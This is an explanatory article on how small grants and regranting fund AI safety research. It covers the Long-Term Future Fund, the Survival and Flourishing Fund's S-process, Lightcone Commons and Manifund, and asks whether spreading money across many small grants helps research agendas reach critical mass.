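# Small grants and regranting in AI safety: seeding research agendas or spreading money too thin

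## Who makes small grants in AI safety, and why the size of an effort might matter

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, through technical research on AI systems and through work on the laws and institutions that govern them. Outside the AI companies, much of the money for it comes from private donors and from the foundations and funds that act for them. Some of these funds make many small grants, often of a few tens of thousands of dollars, to a single researcher or to a project that has barely started. Whether this is a good way to fund research depends partly on how the value of a line of work changes with the amount spent on it. It also depends on whether anyone later paid to continue the work that the small grants started.

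### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, profiles thirteen of them. Most give large sums to organizations they have sought out. Small grants to people who apply have come mainly from a handful of funders.

The oldest of these was the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Donors paid into a common pool, and a team of managers chose the grants. The fund's remit was the long-term future of humanity, though in later years the managers spent mostly on AI. They recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few others were making AI safety grants when they started. An early call for applications asked for projects that needed between $10,000 and about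 $100,000. One example was a researcher who wanted a few months to work on an open problem in AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The typical recipients were individuals and very small teams. The fund closed in August 2026, when its managers stepped back.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 and has been funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The first $2 million or so came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn supported. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026. The organizers call it a "virtual fund" because they collect applications and have a changing group of independent assessors judge them, so that donors can decide where to give. Recipients are typically charities or projects hosted by charities. The fund could not pay individuals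 at the start, and individual researchers still tend to appear in its lists under a host's name. In 2026, for instance, the assessors recommended $26,000 for research led by Petr Salaba, payable to the nonprofit Epistea. The same list includes grants of more than $3 million, so small grants are only part of what the fund does.

In 2023 Austin Chen, who had earlier worked on the prediction market Manifold, started Manifund, a website where people post projects publicly and anyone can fund them. It is best known for regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to grant as they judge best. Manifund opened its program with 14 regrantors and budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. One anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million available. The organizers expected to do best with people and organizations seeking $1,000 to $200,000.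 They took the model from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in late 2022. The fund had paid out about $100 million in six months.

Two more funders appeared in the summer of 2026. In July Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion forum LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of grants. It has no endowment. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year may join, and donors can choose projects themselves or follow the advice of evaluators, who review applications and recommend how much each should get. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it. Charities, companies and individuals can all apply, and evaluators may also recommend someone who hasn't applied. The platform's organizers expected the first round to total about $45 million, and the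 funders have since settled its grants.

In August the Centre for Effective Altruism's grantmaking arm, EA Funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund to take over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking. It started with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million, nearly all from the old fund's remaining balance. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the fund usually grants $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organizations, and existing organizations with a new project.

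These funders draw on fewer independent sources of money than their number suggests. Tallinn and Moskovitz both pay into the Survival and Flourishing Fund and into Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its final funds into the first Lightcone round, where two of its managers, Habryka and Caleb Parikh, also served as evaluators. An applicant turned down by one of these funders can apply to another, but the same person may well evaluate the application.

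Moskovitz is also, with Cari Tuna, the main source of money for Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder in the field. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $352 million in August alone for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training and recruitment of people). The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants in its nine years, totaling just under $35 million, or about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in that one month.

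### The shape of the returns

The case for small grants depends on how research output grows with funding. Ten times the money could buy much less than ten times the research, or much more.

The natural unit here is the agenda, a line of research with a shared question and method that several people could pursue. One example is AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. Researchers in this area ask how to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to subvert its overseers, and they test their answers by having attackers try to defeat the safeguards. One person can start an agenda, but others can join and build on the results.

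A common guess is that the value of an agenda's research follows an S-shaped curve as its total funding grows. The curve is nearly flat at first, because a lone researcher with six months' pay spends much of the time reading, setting up tools and looking for the next grant, and has nobody close at hand to catch mistakes. It steepens as a second and third researcher share code and criticize each other's drafts, and an engineer makes everyone's experiments faster. Over this range, each further dollar achieves more than the one before, which economists call increasing returns. Eventually the curve flattens again, because the best ideas already have people working on them and new hires add less. Each further dollar then achieves less than the one before, which is called diminishing returns. The threshold, or critical mass, is the level of funding or staff at which the curve begins to steepen.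 Below it, the agenda produces little.

As a made-up example, suppose that an agenda produces 1 unit of useful research with $100,000, 20 units with $500,000, 50 with $1 million, 70 with $2 million and 80 with $4 million. A funder has $4 million and a long list of equally good agendas.

| Number of agendas | Money for each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $100,000 | 1 | 40 |
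| 8 | $500,000 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | $1 million | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | $2 million | 70 | 140 |
| 1 | $4 million | 80 | 80 |

Splitting the money into forty small grants loses four fifths of what it could have bought, and putting it all into one agenda loses more than half.

Suppose a funder divides a budget *B* equally among *n* agendas, so that each receives *x* = *B*/*n* dollars. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of an agenda that receives *x* dollars, with *V*(0) = 0. The total value is then *n* × *V*(*x*) = *B* × *V*(*x*)/*x*. Since *B* is fixed, the funder should choose the grant size that maximizes *V*(*x*)/*x*, the average value per dollar.

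If returns diminish from the first dollar, the average return per dollar is highest for the smallest grants. Spreading money is then safe, because a bad pick wastes little money and only paperwork limits how far a funder should divide the budget. If returns increase without end, the average keeps rising and one agenda should get everything. On an S-shaped curve, the average rises, peaks somewhat beyond the steepest point, and then falls. Whether to spread money then depends on where a typical grant falls relative to the peak. In the extreme case, where an agenda produces nothing below its threshold, a funder who gives every applicant slightly too little wastes the entire budget.

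As Habryka explains Lightcone Commons, each participant ranks projects roughly by funding the best one until the next dollar to it does no more good than a dollar to the runner-up, then funding both until a third is as good. This works where returns diminish, but it can mislead on the flat early part of an S-curve, where the next dollar to a tiny agenda looks like a poor use of money even when the next million would be an excellent one. A participant has to rank such an agenda by the good that larger sum would do.

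People in the field name very different sums for how much money a research agenda needs before it can make real progress. The staff of EA Funds write that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, and that funding at this size is "often all-or-nothing." A small grant can meet that threshold. Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, is working at a much larger scale, with a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Its founders want "a critical mass of world-class researchers" in close contact with one another across several research areas, with a lot of computing power. They don't deny that small nonprofits do good work, but they say it happens too slowly to keep up with the AI companies.

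These two claims can both be true, because it may cost $25,000 to find out whether an idea is any good and hundreds of times that to pursue it properly. But both claims come from people raising money or hiring, and neither is a measurement.

The simple graph also leaves out the fact that an agenda can have several funders. The horizontal axis should be read as total funding from all sources, so a grant that looks tiny in one donor's records may be a small part of a much larger sum. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the research group Dovetail was to receive $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz. Anyone who saw only Tallinn's grant would greatly underestimate Dovetail's size.

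This picture also leaves out time. A seed grant is early money for a person or project with little or no earlier funding, and nobody expects it to carry an agenda all the way up the curve. That takes follow-on funding, which is later and usually larger money for work that a seed grant started. It hardly matters that the seed grant alone fell short of the threshold if follow-on funding arrives. Without it, the agenda stays on the flat part of the curve, and the seed grant has produced little beyond the knowledge that someone tried.

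### Three uses of a small grant

Much small-grant money was never meant to start a research agenda. The programs of BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization that began making grants on a large scale in 2026, separate the different uses of small grants more clearly than most. Manifund lists the terms of each program.

BlueDot's Seed Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months to start a new project or organization. When the project is a line of research that others could join, somebody has to ask how much funding it will need to reach critical mass, the point at which the work becomes useful, and who will pay for it.

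Its Career Transition Grants, which generally start at $20,000, go to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or on biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. These grants succeed if the recipient ends up in a good job. Many recipients will join an agenda that is already well past its threshold, and they don't need one of their own. There may still be a minimum grant size, since three weeks' pay is too little to retrain anyone, but it applies to one person's career, and a single grant can meet it.

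Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 can pay for small projects, travel, events and other small costs. A plane ticket to a conference, for example, has a set price and needs no further funding after the trip. Other funders also pay for one-off items. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $30,000 for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics.

The categories overlap. Six months' pay for a newcomer with an original idea brings a person into the field and may also start an agenda, and the Long-Term Future Fund made grants of this kind. But judging whether money is spread too thin requires keeping the uses separate. By November 1, 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 Rapid Grants and 95 Career Transition Grants. Much of the money went on salaries for people changing careers, so the total of 1,276 grants doesn't show how many research projects BlueDot funded. Only grants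 meant to start an agenda directly raise the problem of critical mass, and there are two views about those grants.

One view is that many small grants find and start research agendas that no large funder would have thought to look for, and that larger funders later expand the good ones. Another is that spreading money this way leaves most projects too small to be useful, and that fewer, larger grants would achieve more.

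## How the S-process divides money among projects

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use versions of the S-process to divide their money. The procedure has no built-in preference for small or large grants. Software calculates the size of every grant from numbers that evaluators and funders enter, and those numbers largely determine whether a round makes a few large grants or many small ones.

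Tallinn and Habryka developed the procedure with Kevin Arlin, Jason Moggridge and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The S stands for "simulation," because participants can try different settings and see where the money would go before anyone commits to a grant.

### From applications to grants

Once applications are in, the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The evaluators say how interested they are in investigating each application and declare any conflicts of interest. Their colleagues vote on whether a conflict should bar an evaluator from judging a project. The evaluators then read, make inquiries and write notes.

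For each application, evaluators enter a marginal value function rather than a proposed grant size. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do for the project at each level of funding. In its simplest form, the curve is a straight line set by two numbers: the value of the first dollar, and the amount of funding at which another dollar would add nothing. A third setting bends the line. The units don't matter, because the software only compares curves from the same evaluator.

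Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 to divide between two projects, Alpha and Beta. The first dollar to Alpha is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to Beta is worth 6, and the value also falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $300,000. Alpha gets everything until it has $80,000, when its next dollar is also worth 6. After that, both projects receive money, and the money runs out when the next dollar to either is worth 5. Alpha ends up with $100,000 and Beta with $50,000. By this evaluator's estimates, no other split does more good, because moving money from one project to the other would lose more value than it gained.

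Now suppose the evaluator decides that Alpha could use up to $400,000, and changes nothing else. Alpha's line then falls more slowly, and its next dollar is still worth 6.25 when it has the whole $150,000. Beta therefore no longer gets a grant, even though the evaluator values the first dollar to each project exactly as before.

Evaluators can get that number wrong. Zach, an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, describes a case in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). A colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When Zach objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another evaluator, who suspected the story was about them, replied that the figure made more sense in context. Either way, a low limit on every project spreads money to more recipients, including lower-ranked ones.

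Funders also draw curves, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes as expressing how much each funder values deferring to each evaluator. A funder might trust one evaluator above all the others for the first $2 million but expect that person to run short of good ideas after that.

The software then hands out the money in small steps, such as $1,000 at a time. A funder's next $1,000 goes to the evaluator the funder values most at that point, and then to the project that evaluator values most. The software updates all the curves and repeats the step until the money is gone. If somebody else's money has already fully funded an evaluator's favorite project, the evaluator's share goes to the next one, so the grants the software credits to an evaluator can look like an odd set of priorities.

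Nobody knows during the round how much money each evaluator will direct, so the curves have to make sense for any budget. The evaluators meet several times to debate the curves, and the software highlights where they disagree most. They can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders can read the notes and adjust how much they defer to each evaluator. The funders have the final say and can make grants that the process didn't recommend.

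According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process was designed to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, rather than projects that excite every evaluator. Suppose two evaluators direct $100,000 each, and three projects could each use $100,000. The first evaluator values a dollar to the three projects at 10, 6 and 0, and the second values it at 0, 6 and 10. A committee that averaged the scores would fund the second project first. Under the S-process, each evaluator would fund their favorite, and the second project would get nothing even though both evaluators quite like it.

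The S-process gives an odd new agenda a better chance than a vote would. It probably also increases the number of grantees, because six evaluators with different tastes can have six different first choices.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the cost

Participants in Lightcone Commons rank projects in the order they would fund them if nobody else were giving money in the round. When several of them want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

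Suppose funder A has $1 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while funder B has $500,000 and wants it to have $150,000. Both want the first $100,000 spent, so they split it two to one, with A paying $66,667 and B paying $33,333. Only B wants the last $50,000 spent, so B pays all of it.

The same rule covers any number of participants. Let *B*ᵢ be the budget of participant *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be the total that this participant wants the project to have. Once the project has *x* dollars, participant *i* pays *B*ᵢ / Σ*B*ⱼ of the next dollar, where the sum covers everyone whose *c*ⱼ is still above *x*. A participant pays nothing more once the project's total reaches their limit, *c*ᵢ. If funder C joins with a budget of $500,000 and a limit of $50,000, the three funders pay as follows.

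| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Next $50,000 | $33,333 | $16,667 | $0 |
| Last $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Total | $58,333 | $79,167 | $12,500 |

When C joins, A spends about $8,300 less and B about $4,200 less, and that money goes to the next projects on their lists. Lightcone Commons therefore advises evaluators to rank many more projects than their own budget could cover.

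The rule is meant to end a standoff in which each donor waits for the others to give first. The organizers of Lightcone Commons observe that donors would rather give last, because whatever others contribute leaves them more money for the projects nobody else wants to fund. Startup investors, by contrast, like to invest first because early shares are the cheapest.

Splitting the cost doesn't remove the temptation to leave a project for others to fund. If A left the project off the list in the two-funder case, B would pay the whole $150,000 and A would keep $66,667. But participants can normally see one another's funding orders, and when one funder changes an allocation, the others may change theirs in response. The round closes only when every funder has approved the result. The organizers call the method "good enough."

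Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. Funders who give large amounts pay a lower rate. At the full rate, an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organization or to fifty individuals, even though checking fifty applicants takes far longer. The fee therefore gives evaluators some reason to prefer fewer, larger grants.

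### Projects that need a minimum sum

Allocating money one dollar at a time can leave out a project that needs a minimum sum. Suppose a research group needs $200,000 to hire two people for a year and can do nothing useful with less. With the full sum, it produces 1.6 million units of value, or 8 per dollar, while every other project in the round produces 5 per dollar. Moving $200,000 from those projects to the group would add 600,000 units. But the software gives the group nothing, because the first dollar would produce no value there and would always do more good elsewhere.

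An evaluator can't even enter that curve in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, which forces every curve to stay level or fall.

The evaluator can work around this by valuing every dollar up to $200,000 at the average, which is 8, and every dollar after that at zero. A level line followed by a drop meets the software's requirement, and the group gets its full $200,000 before any other project gets a dollar. Because each curve has only three settings, the evaluator may have to approximate this shape with a line that stays high for a while and then falls steeply. This workaround is inferred from the allocation rule and is not official guidance.

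It also works for an S-shaped curve, like that of the earlier made-up agenda whose average value per dollar peaked at $1 million. The evaluator enters that peak average, 5 units per $100,000, for the whole first million, then 2 units per $100,000 for the second million and 0.5 from there to $4 million. Adding up these values gives the concave envelope of the true curve, which is the lowest curve without increasing returns that never falls below it.

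The adjusted curve still can't represent an all-or-nothing project. It assigns 800,000 units of value to the research group's first $100,000, although that money alone produces none. This doesn't matter if the group gets the other $100,000, but if the evaluator's money runs out at $120,000, the group has a grant it can't use.

The problem is worse when two such groups tie. If both are valued at 8 per dollar and $200,000 is left, the software may alternate between them and give each $100,000, too little to be useful. Evaluators can't easily predict this because the funders settle the budgets only at the end. Someone has to read the final list and either top up or drop any project left underfunded.

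The software counts everyone's money toward the same total, which helps projects that need a minimum amount. If a group needs $200,000, two evaluators who each direct $100,000 can fund it together, provided both rate it highly enough. If only one evaluator believes in the group, the funders must have trusted that person with at least $200,000.

Participants in Lightcone Commons can also place the group's whole $200,000 near the top of their funding order. The money can still run out partway through that amount, and the platform's published rules set no minimum grant.

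### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds take months, and a project that is about to run out of money may not last that long. A speculation grant is a fast grant that one person, called a Speculator, can approve between rounds. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators, and each has a budget. There are 30 to 40 of them, according to a reply to the essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, an average of at least $200,000 each. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

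These grants also largely determine which applications enter the main round. The application form requests one automatically, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who get one. An evaluator can let in an application that every Speculator passed over, but more than 95% of the applications evaluators assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant. An unusual project therefore generally needs strong support from at least one Speculator and then from at least one evaluator.

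The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the results of a later round to adjust the Speculators' budgets, through what it calls "impact futures." Speculators gain by backing applicants whom the evaluators in that round go on to favor, but they don't know who those evaluators will be. This gives them a reason to pick projects that will impress the next evaluators, and a very strange idea may not impress them even if it is good.

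Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement with a simpler way of paying people back. A funder can give someone, called a direct grantor, a budget to make grants immediately and without anyone else's agreement. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project $50,000, the first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the remaining $40,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower, though funders can refill part of it when a project narrowly missed an award.

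If the round funds the project, the early grant doesn't increase the total the project receives, but part of the money arrives sooner. The project also keeps the early grant if the round turns it down.

### The 2026 round

Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed on April 22. The fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and have the money paid out by the end of the year. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but by 2026 the main round was annual. If the next round keeps to the same calendar, someone who applied a week late will wait until September 2027 for a decision, though they could still get a speculation grant in the meantime.

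Evaluators also had about 200 applications to consider, up from about 120 in the last round, in 2025. The fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach writes that the task took far longer. One instruction was to spend an hour glancing at every application and scoring how much it deserved a closer look, which allows about 18 seconds each. Evaluators also had to form an opinion on at least 50. Zach doesn't recall reading any application in full, and says that evaluators often worked from AI summaries instead. The software was buggy and sometimes deleted notes.

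Staff at Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, replied. They found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text, and offered to help restore them. They pointed out that evaluators could divide the closer investigations among themselves, and that speculation grants exist to get money out faster. They also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would bring in more careless applications.

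The form takes about as long to fill in for $30,000 as for $3 million, so it puts off small applicants most, which is a problem for a fund that wants to find small projects. Zach calls the form exceptionally long, but a scientist used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, found it easy by comparison.

According to Zach, the fund also tried out confusing eligibility rules, partly to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money, and these rules wasted evaluators' time and left applicants unsure whether they qualified. Another evaluator from the round endorsed Zach's criticisms and had a further concern, but held off describing it because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September.

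Zach wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* before the funders had decided on any grants, and criticized the process more than the likely results. Zach guessed, partly from past rounds, that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system would achieve with the same budget. The complaints about workload and delay are better supported, because they come from direct experience and the staff mostly disputed other details.

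The most worrying complaint for seed grants, which depend on follow-on funding, is Zach's observation that nobody at the fund is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. A foundation can assign a staff member to do this and promise more money if the first results are good. An evaluator in the S-process cannot make that commitment, because the funders may not listen to the same person next time.

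The S-process has some continuity between rounds. According to the reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, three to six of the six to twelve evaluators typically return from an earlier round, and the staff and the Speculators stay on. These people can remember a promising project, but they can't commit next year's money to it.

Temporary evaluators are also badly placed to identify research that ought to exist and then find people to do it. One commenter on the essay has tried this in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. Each such grant takes days to months of work, which is easily wasted if no funder has already set money aside. Speculators can do some of this work, but the commenter thinks their budgets are too small for biology, where a grant is more likely to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars than tens of thousands. In 2024 the fund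 set up a separate Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka announced Lightcone Commons as a replacement for parts of the S-process he disliked. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to get a full hearing. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and skip meetings, though funders will probably trust them less if they never discuss their choices. The application form has four required sections. Rounds are held every three months, and Habryka hopes to make them monthly, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

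The new rules also make it easier to fund individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend money for an independent researcher only if the researcher has already found a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive and manage the grant. Lightcone Commons acts as the sponsor itself when the work counts as charitable.

Lightcone Commons has evaluators weigh a matching pledge like any other fact about a project. The older fund's software has special settings for these pledges, in which a funder might promise two dollars for every dollar a project raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Zach thought that most evaluators didn't understand the settings and that many had probably left them at their defaults.

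Habryka also dropped separate tracks for particular subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 program had extra tracks for freedom and fairness, and themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. He considers such divisions too opinionated for a platform meant to be neutral, but he lets donors advertise for the work they want. For instance, the nonprofit Ought sponsors an application page named the Epistemics Fund. Its applicants will also be considered in the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

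The lighter workload for evaluators may hurt small, unknown applicants. The older fund makes its evaluators at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. Lightcone Commons has no such rule, and its organizers are asking for thousands of applications. Their staff first read each application and give it one to five stars, topic tags, and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. One commenter on the announcement asked whether the staff's criteria would steer the money before any evaluator had read the applications. This could happen without staff rejecting anyone, if busy evaluators start with the five-star applications and never reach the rest.

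## How the Long-Term Future Fund and the regrantors choose grants

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager read and scored each application, and the fund paid if the score was high enough. It used no curves or allocation software. Regranting is simpler still, since one person with a budget can decide alone. Under both methods, unlike the S-process, somebody decides on one sum for the whole project.

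### Scores and a moving bar

Until 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund ran three grant rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair that February, switched to accepting applications at any time. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Spending rose sevenfold entirely because the fund made more grants, as the average grant fell from about $38,000 to about $35,000.

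Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had other jobs in the field, for instance in AI safety research. Bergal said in 2023 that they generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. Each application had a principal investigator, a manager who took charge of it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and the fund raised it to 2.9 in the summer of 2023.

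Suppose the investigator loves a project and gives it 4.5. If nobody else scores it, it passes easily. If one colleague gives it a 1, the average is 2.75, which clears a bar of 2.5 but not one of 2.9. If a second colleague also gives it a 1, the average falls to about 2.2, which clears only the oldest bar. Raising the bar therefore did the most harm to the chances of grants that managers disagreed about. The scores were rough, though, and managers took care over them mainly when a project was close to the bar.

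The fund's bar determined which grants it made but had little effect on their size. For a researcher's stipend, managers often started from 70% of what the person would earn in industry, paid the requested sum if it was close to that, and otherwise considered adjusting it. When money ran short, the fund made fewer grants rather than shrinking them all. This protects grantees who need a minimum sum, at least for the few months a typical grant covers.

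To show donors what their money would buy, the fund's managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and combined real ones to make fictional examples. Each row below describes a grant that the fund would probably make with that row's budget but not with the budget in the row above.

| Budget for six months | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that AI models fail |
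| $1 million | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into the theory of goal-directed systems, after an earlier training grant with no substantial results |
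| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think is especially important |

The managers become less confident with each row, but the grants don't get steadily smaller. Zhang also described a common borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university whose proposed project appeals to their mentor but not to the fund managers. Such an applicant would have just cleared the 2.0 bar but just missed the 2.5 bar.

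The Long-Term Future Fund didn't usually save money from one year to the next. Its managers planned to seek more applications and lower the bar for funding after a windfall, and to raise the bar after a bad year. The amount donors gave therefore determined how selective the fund was, though they may not have known it.

The collapse of FTX in late 2022 left less money in the field and sent more applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's managers then raised their bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. By July 3, 2023, the fund had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending roughly $1 million a month. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that had cleared the new bar. Not all applicants knew about the hold, and one who had applied in April emailed twice over four months without getting an answer. The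 fund later apologized.

The funding bar peaked around September 2023. Donations then recovered, and by the next payout report the bar had returned to its early 2023 level, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The same proposal could fail in September and pass the following spring, which makes it hard for applicants to decide whether to turn down a job.

### Two of the fund's decisions

The managers disagreed about one grant in that report, $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other online resources for people in AI safety. The grant included $66,000 in stipends for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff. The principal investigator was strongly in favor, but two other managers who looked closely doubted that the work met the bar for funding, which was high at the time.

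Habryka wasn't especially keen on any one of the group's projects, but had heard from many people the group had helped in small ways, and thought good infrastructure work often looks like that. Others worried that mediocre websites would give newcomers a worse impression of the field, and that the group was spreading itself too thin with about fifteen projects. Critics make the same complaint about small grants in general. The managers voted and the grant passed.

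Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned toward approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because they thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible big success than mild approval from everyone. The S-process builds the same preference into its software. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the preference was a habit that worked against the averaging rule and depended on unconvinced colleagues staying neutral.

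Habryka also supported funding the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, even though he disagreed with most of the research directions Turner had chosen. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, then $115,411 for a team that Turner led in 2023. In April 2023 it approved another $220,000 for a year's work. Habryka counted these grants among the fund's best of recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from ideas he thought would lead nowhere. Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

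The sums grew as the managers learned more about Turner. A fund with a stable team can do this more easily than a panel of evaluators that changes every round, although the Long-Term Future Fund also lost several managers in these years.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial

Large-scale regranting in AI safety began with the FTX Future Fund. Its announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, invited people with good ideas that the staff were likely to miss. The first 21 regrantors had about six months to spend their budgets, and the fund did not publish their names. Staff screened each grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems. They were less willing to approve money for organizations that the usual funders already supported.

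By June 2022 the program had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget of their own. The fund had set aside over $100 million, and regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. One regrantor read law student Braden Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay Leach to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for Leach to choose it over a law firm's offer.

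In its June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund called regranting the method it was most excited about. It believed it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects it funded this way. Not counting the regrantors' own time, regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which had drawn more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants.

The staff estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, even without deferring much to the regrantor. This is reassuring about waste, but it is almost no evidence about the quality of the small grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million. The 110 grants below $50,000 came to about $2 million, so the staff could have disliked all of them and still reported 80%.

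More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while others had spent all their money and received more. A program with a hundred regrantors can therefore depend on the networks and tastes of a few dozen of them.

The fund also tied part of regrantors' pay to whether it later funded the projects they had started, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund rewards Speculators for backing projects that later do well. The staff planned a more systematic review after October, but FTX collapsed in November. The favorable verdict dates from a few months into the program, when the staff themselves thought it was too early to tell how the new projects would turn out.

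### Manifund's version

Manifund kept the practice of letting each regrantor decide alone, but its site shows who received each grant, how much, from which regrantor and why. Applicants who need privacy have to apply elsewhere, and the Long-Term Future Fund used to be one option. In the 16 months to April 2023, 52 of that fund's grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish a report on their grants.

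Manifund's staff check each grant before paying it, mainly to confirm that the work counts as charitable and that the recipient is genuine. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Anyone can raise a problem in the public comments, and Manifund paused two of the first 160 or so grants on the site because somebody did. Donors can choose which regrantors to support but can't veto individual grants.

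When speed matters, the money can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a Manifund regrantor recommends the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, but that includes the time spent evaluating the application, while the Manifund figure excludes the time the regrantor takes to decide.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it named its first ten regrantors of the year. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* lists budgets of $350,000 for Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, $200,000 for the researcher Joel Becker, and $125,000 for several others.

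Manifund wants regrantors to have at least one of three qualities, and preferably more: good taste in people and projects, contacts who bring them opportunities that others don't see, and the energy to go out and make grants. Ideally, they would also spend five hours a month on regranting. Manifund looks for people in different countries and different parts of the field, and in 2025 it mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who already had money to give. It has since relaxed this, because professionals also come across projects that are too small or too odd for their employers.

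In 2026 Manifund set out two possible sizes for the program. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 people starting budgets of $100,000 each. With $5 million, 15 regrantors with good records would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. A later post named more than thirty people and proposed giving each of them $50,000 if the program raised $2 million, half of what each person would get under the earlier $2 million plan.

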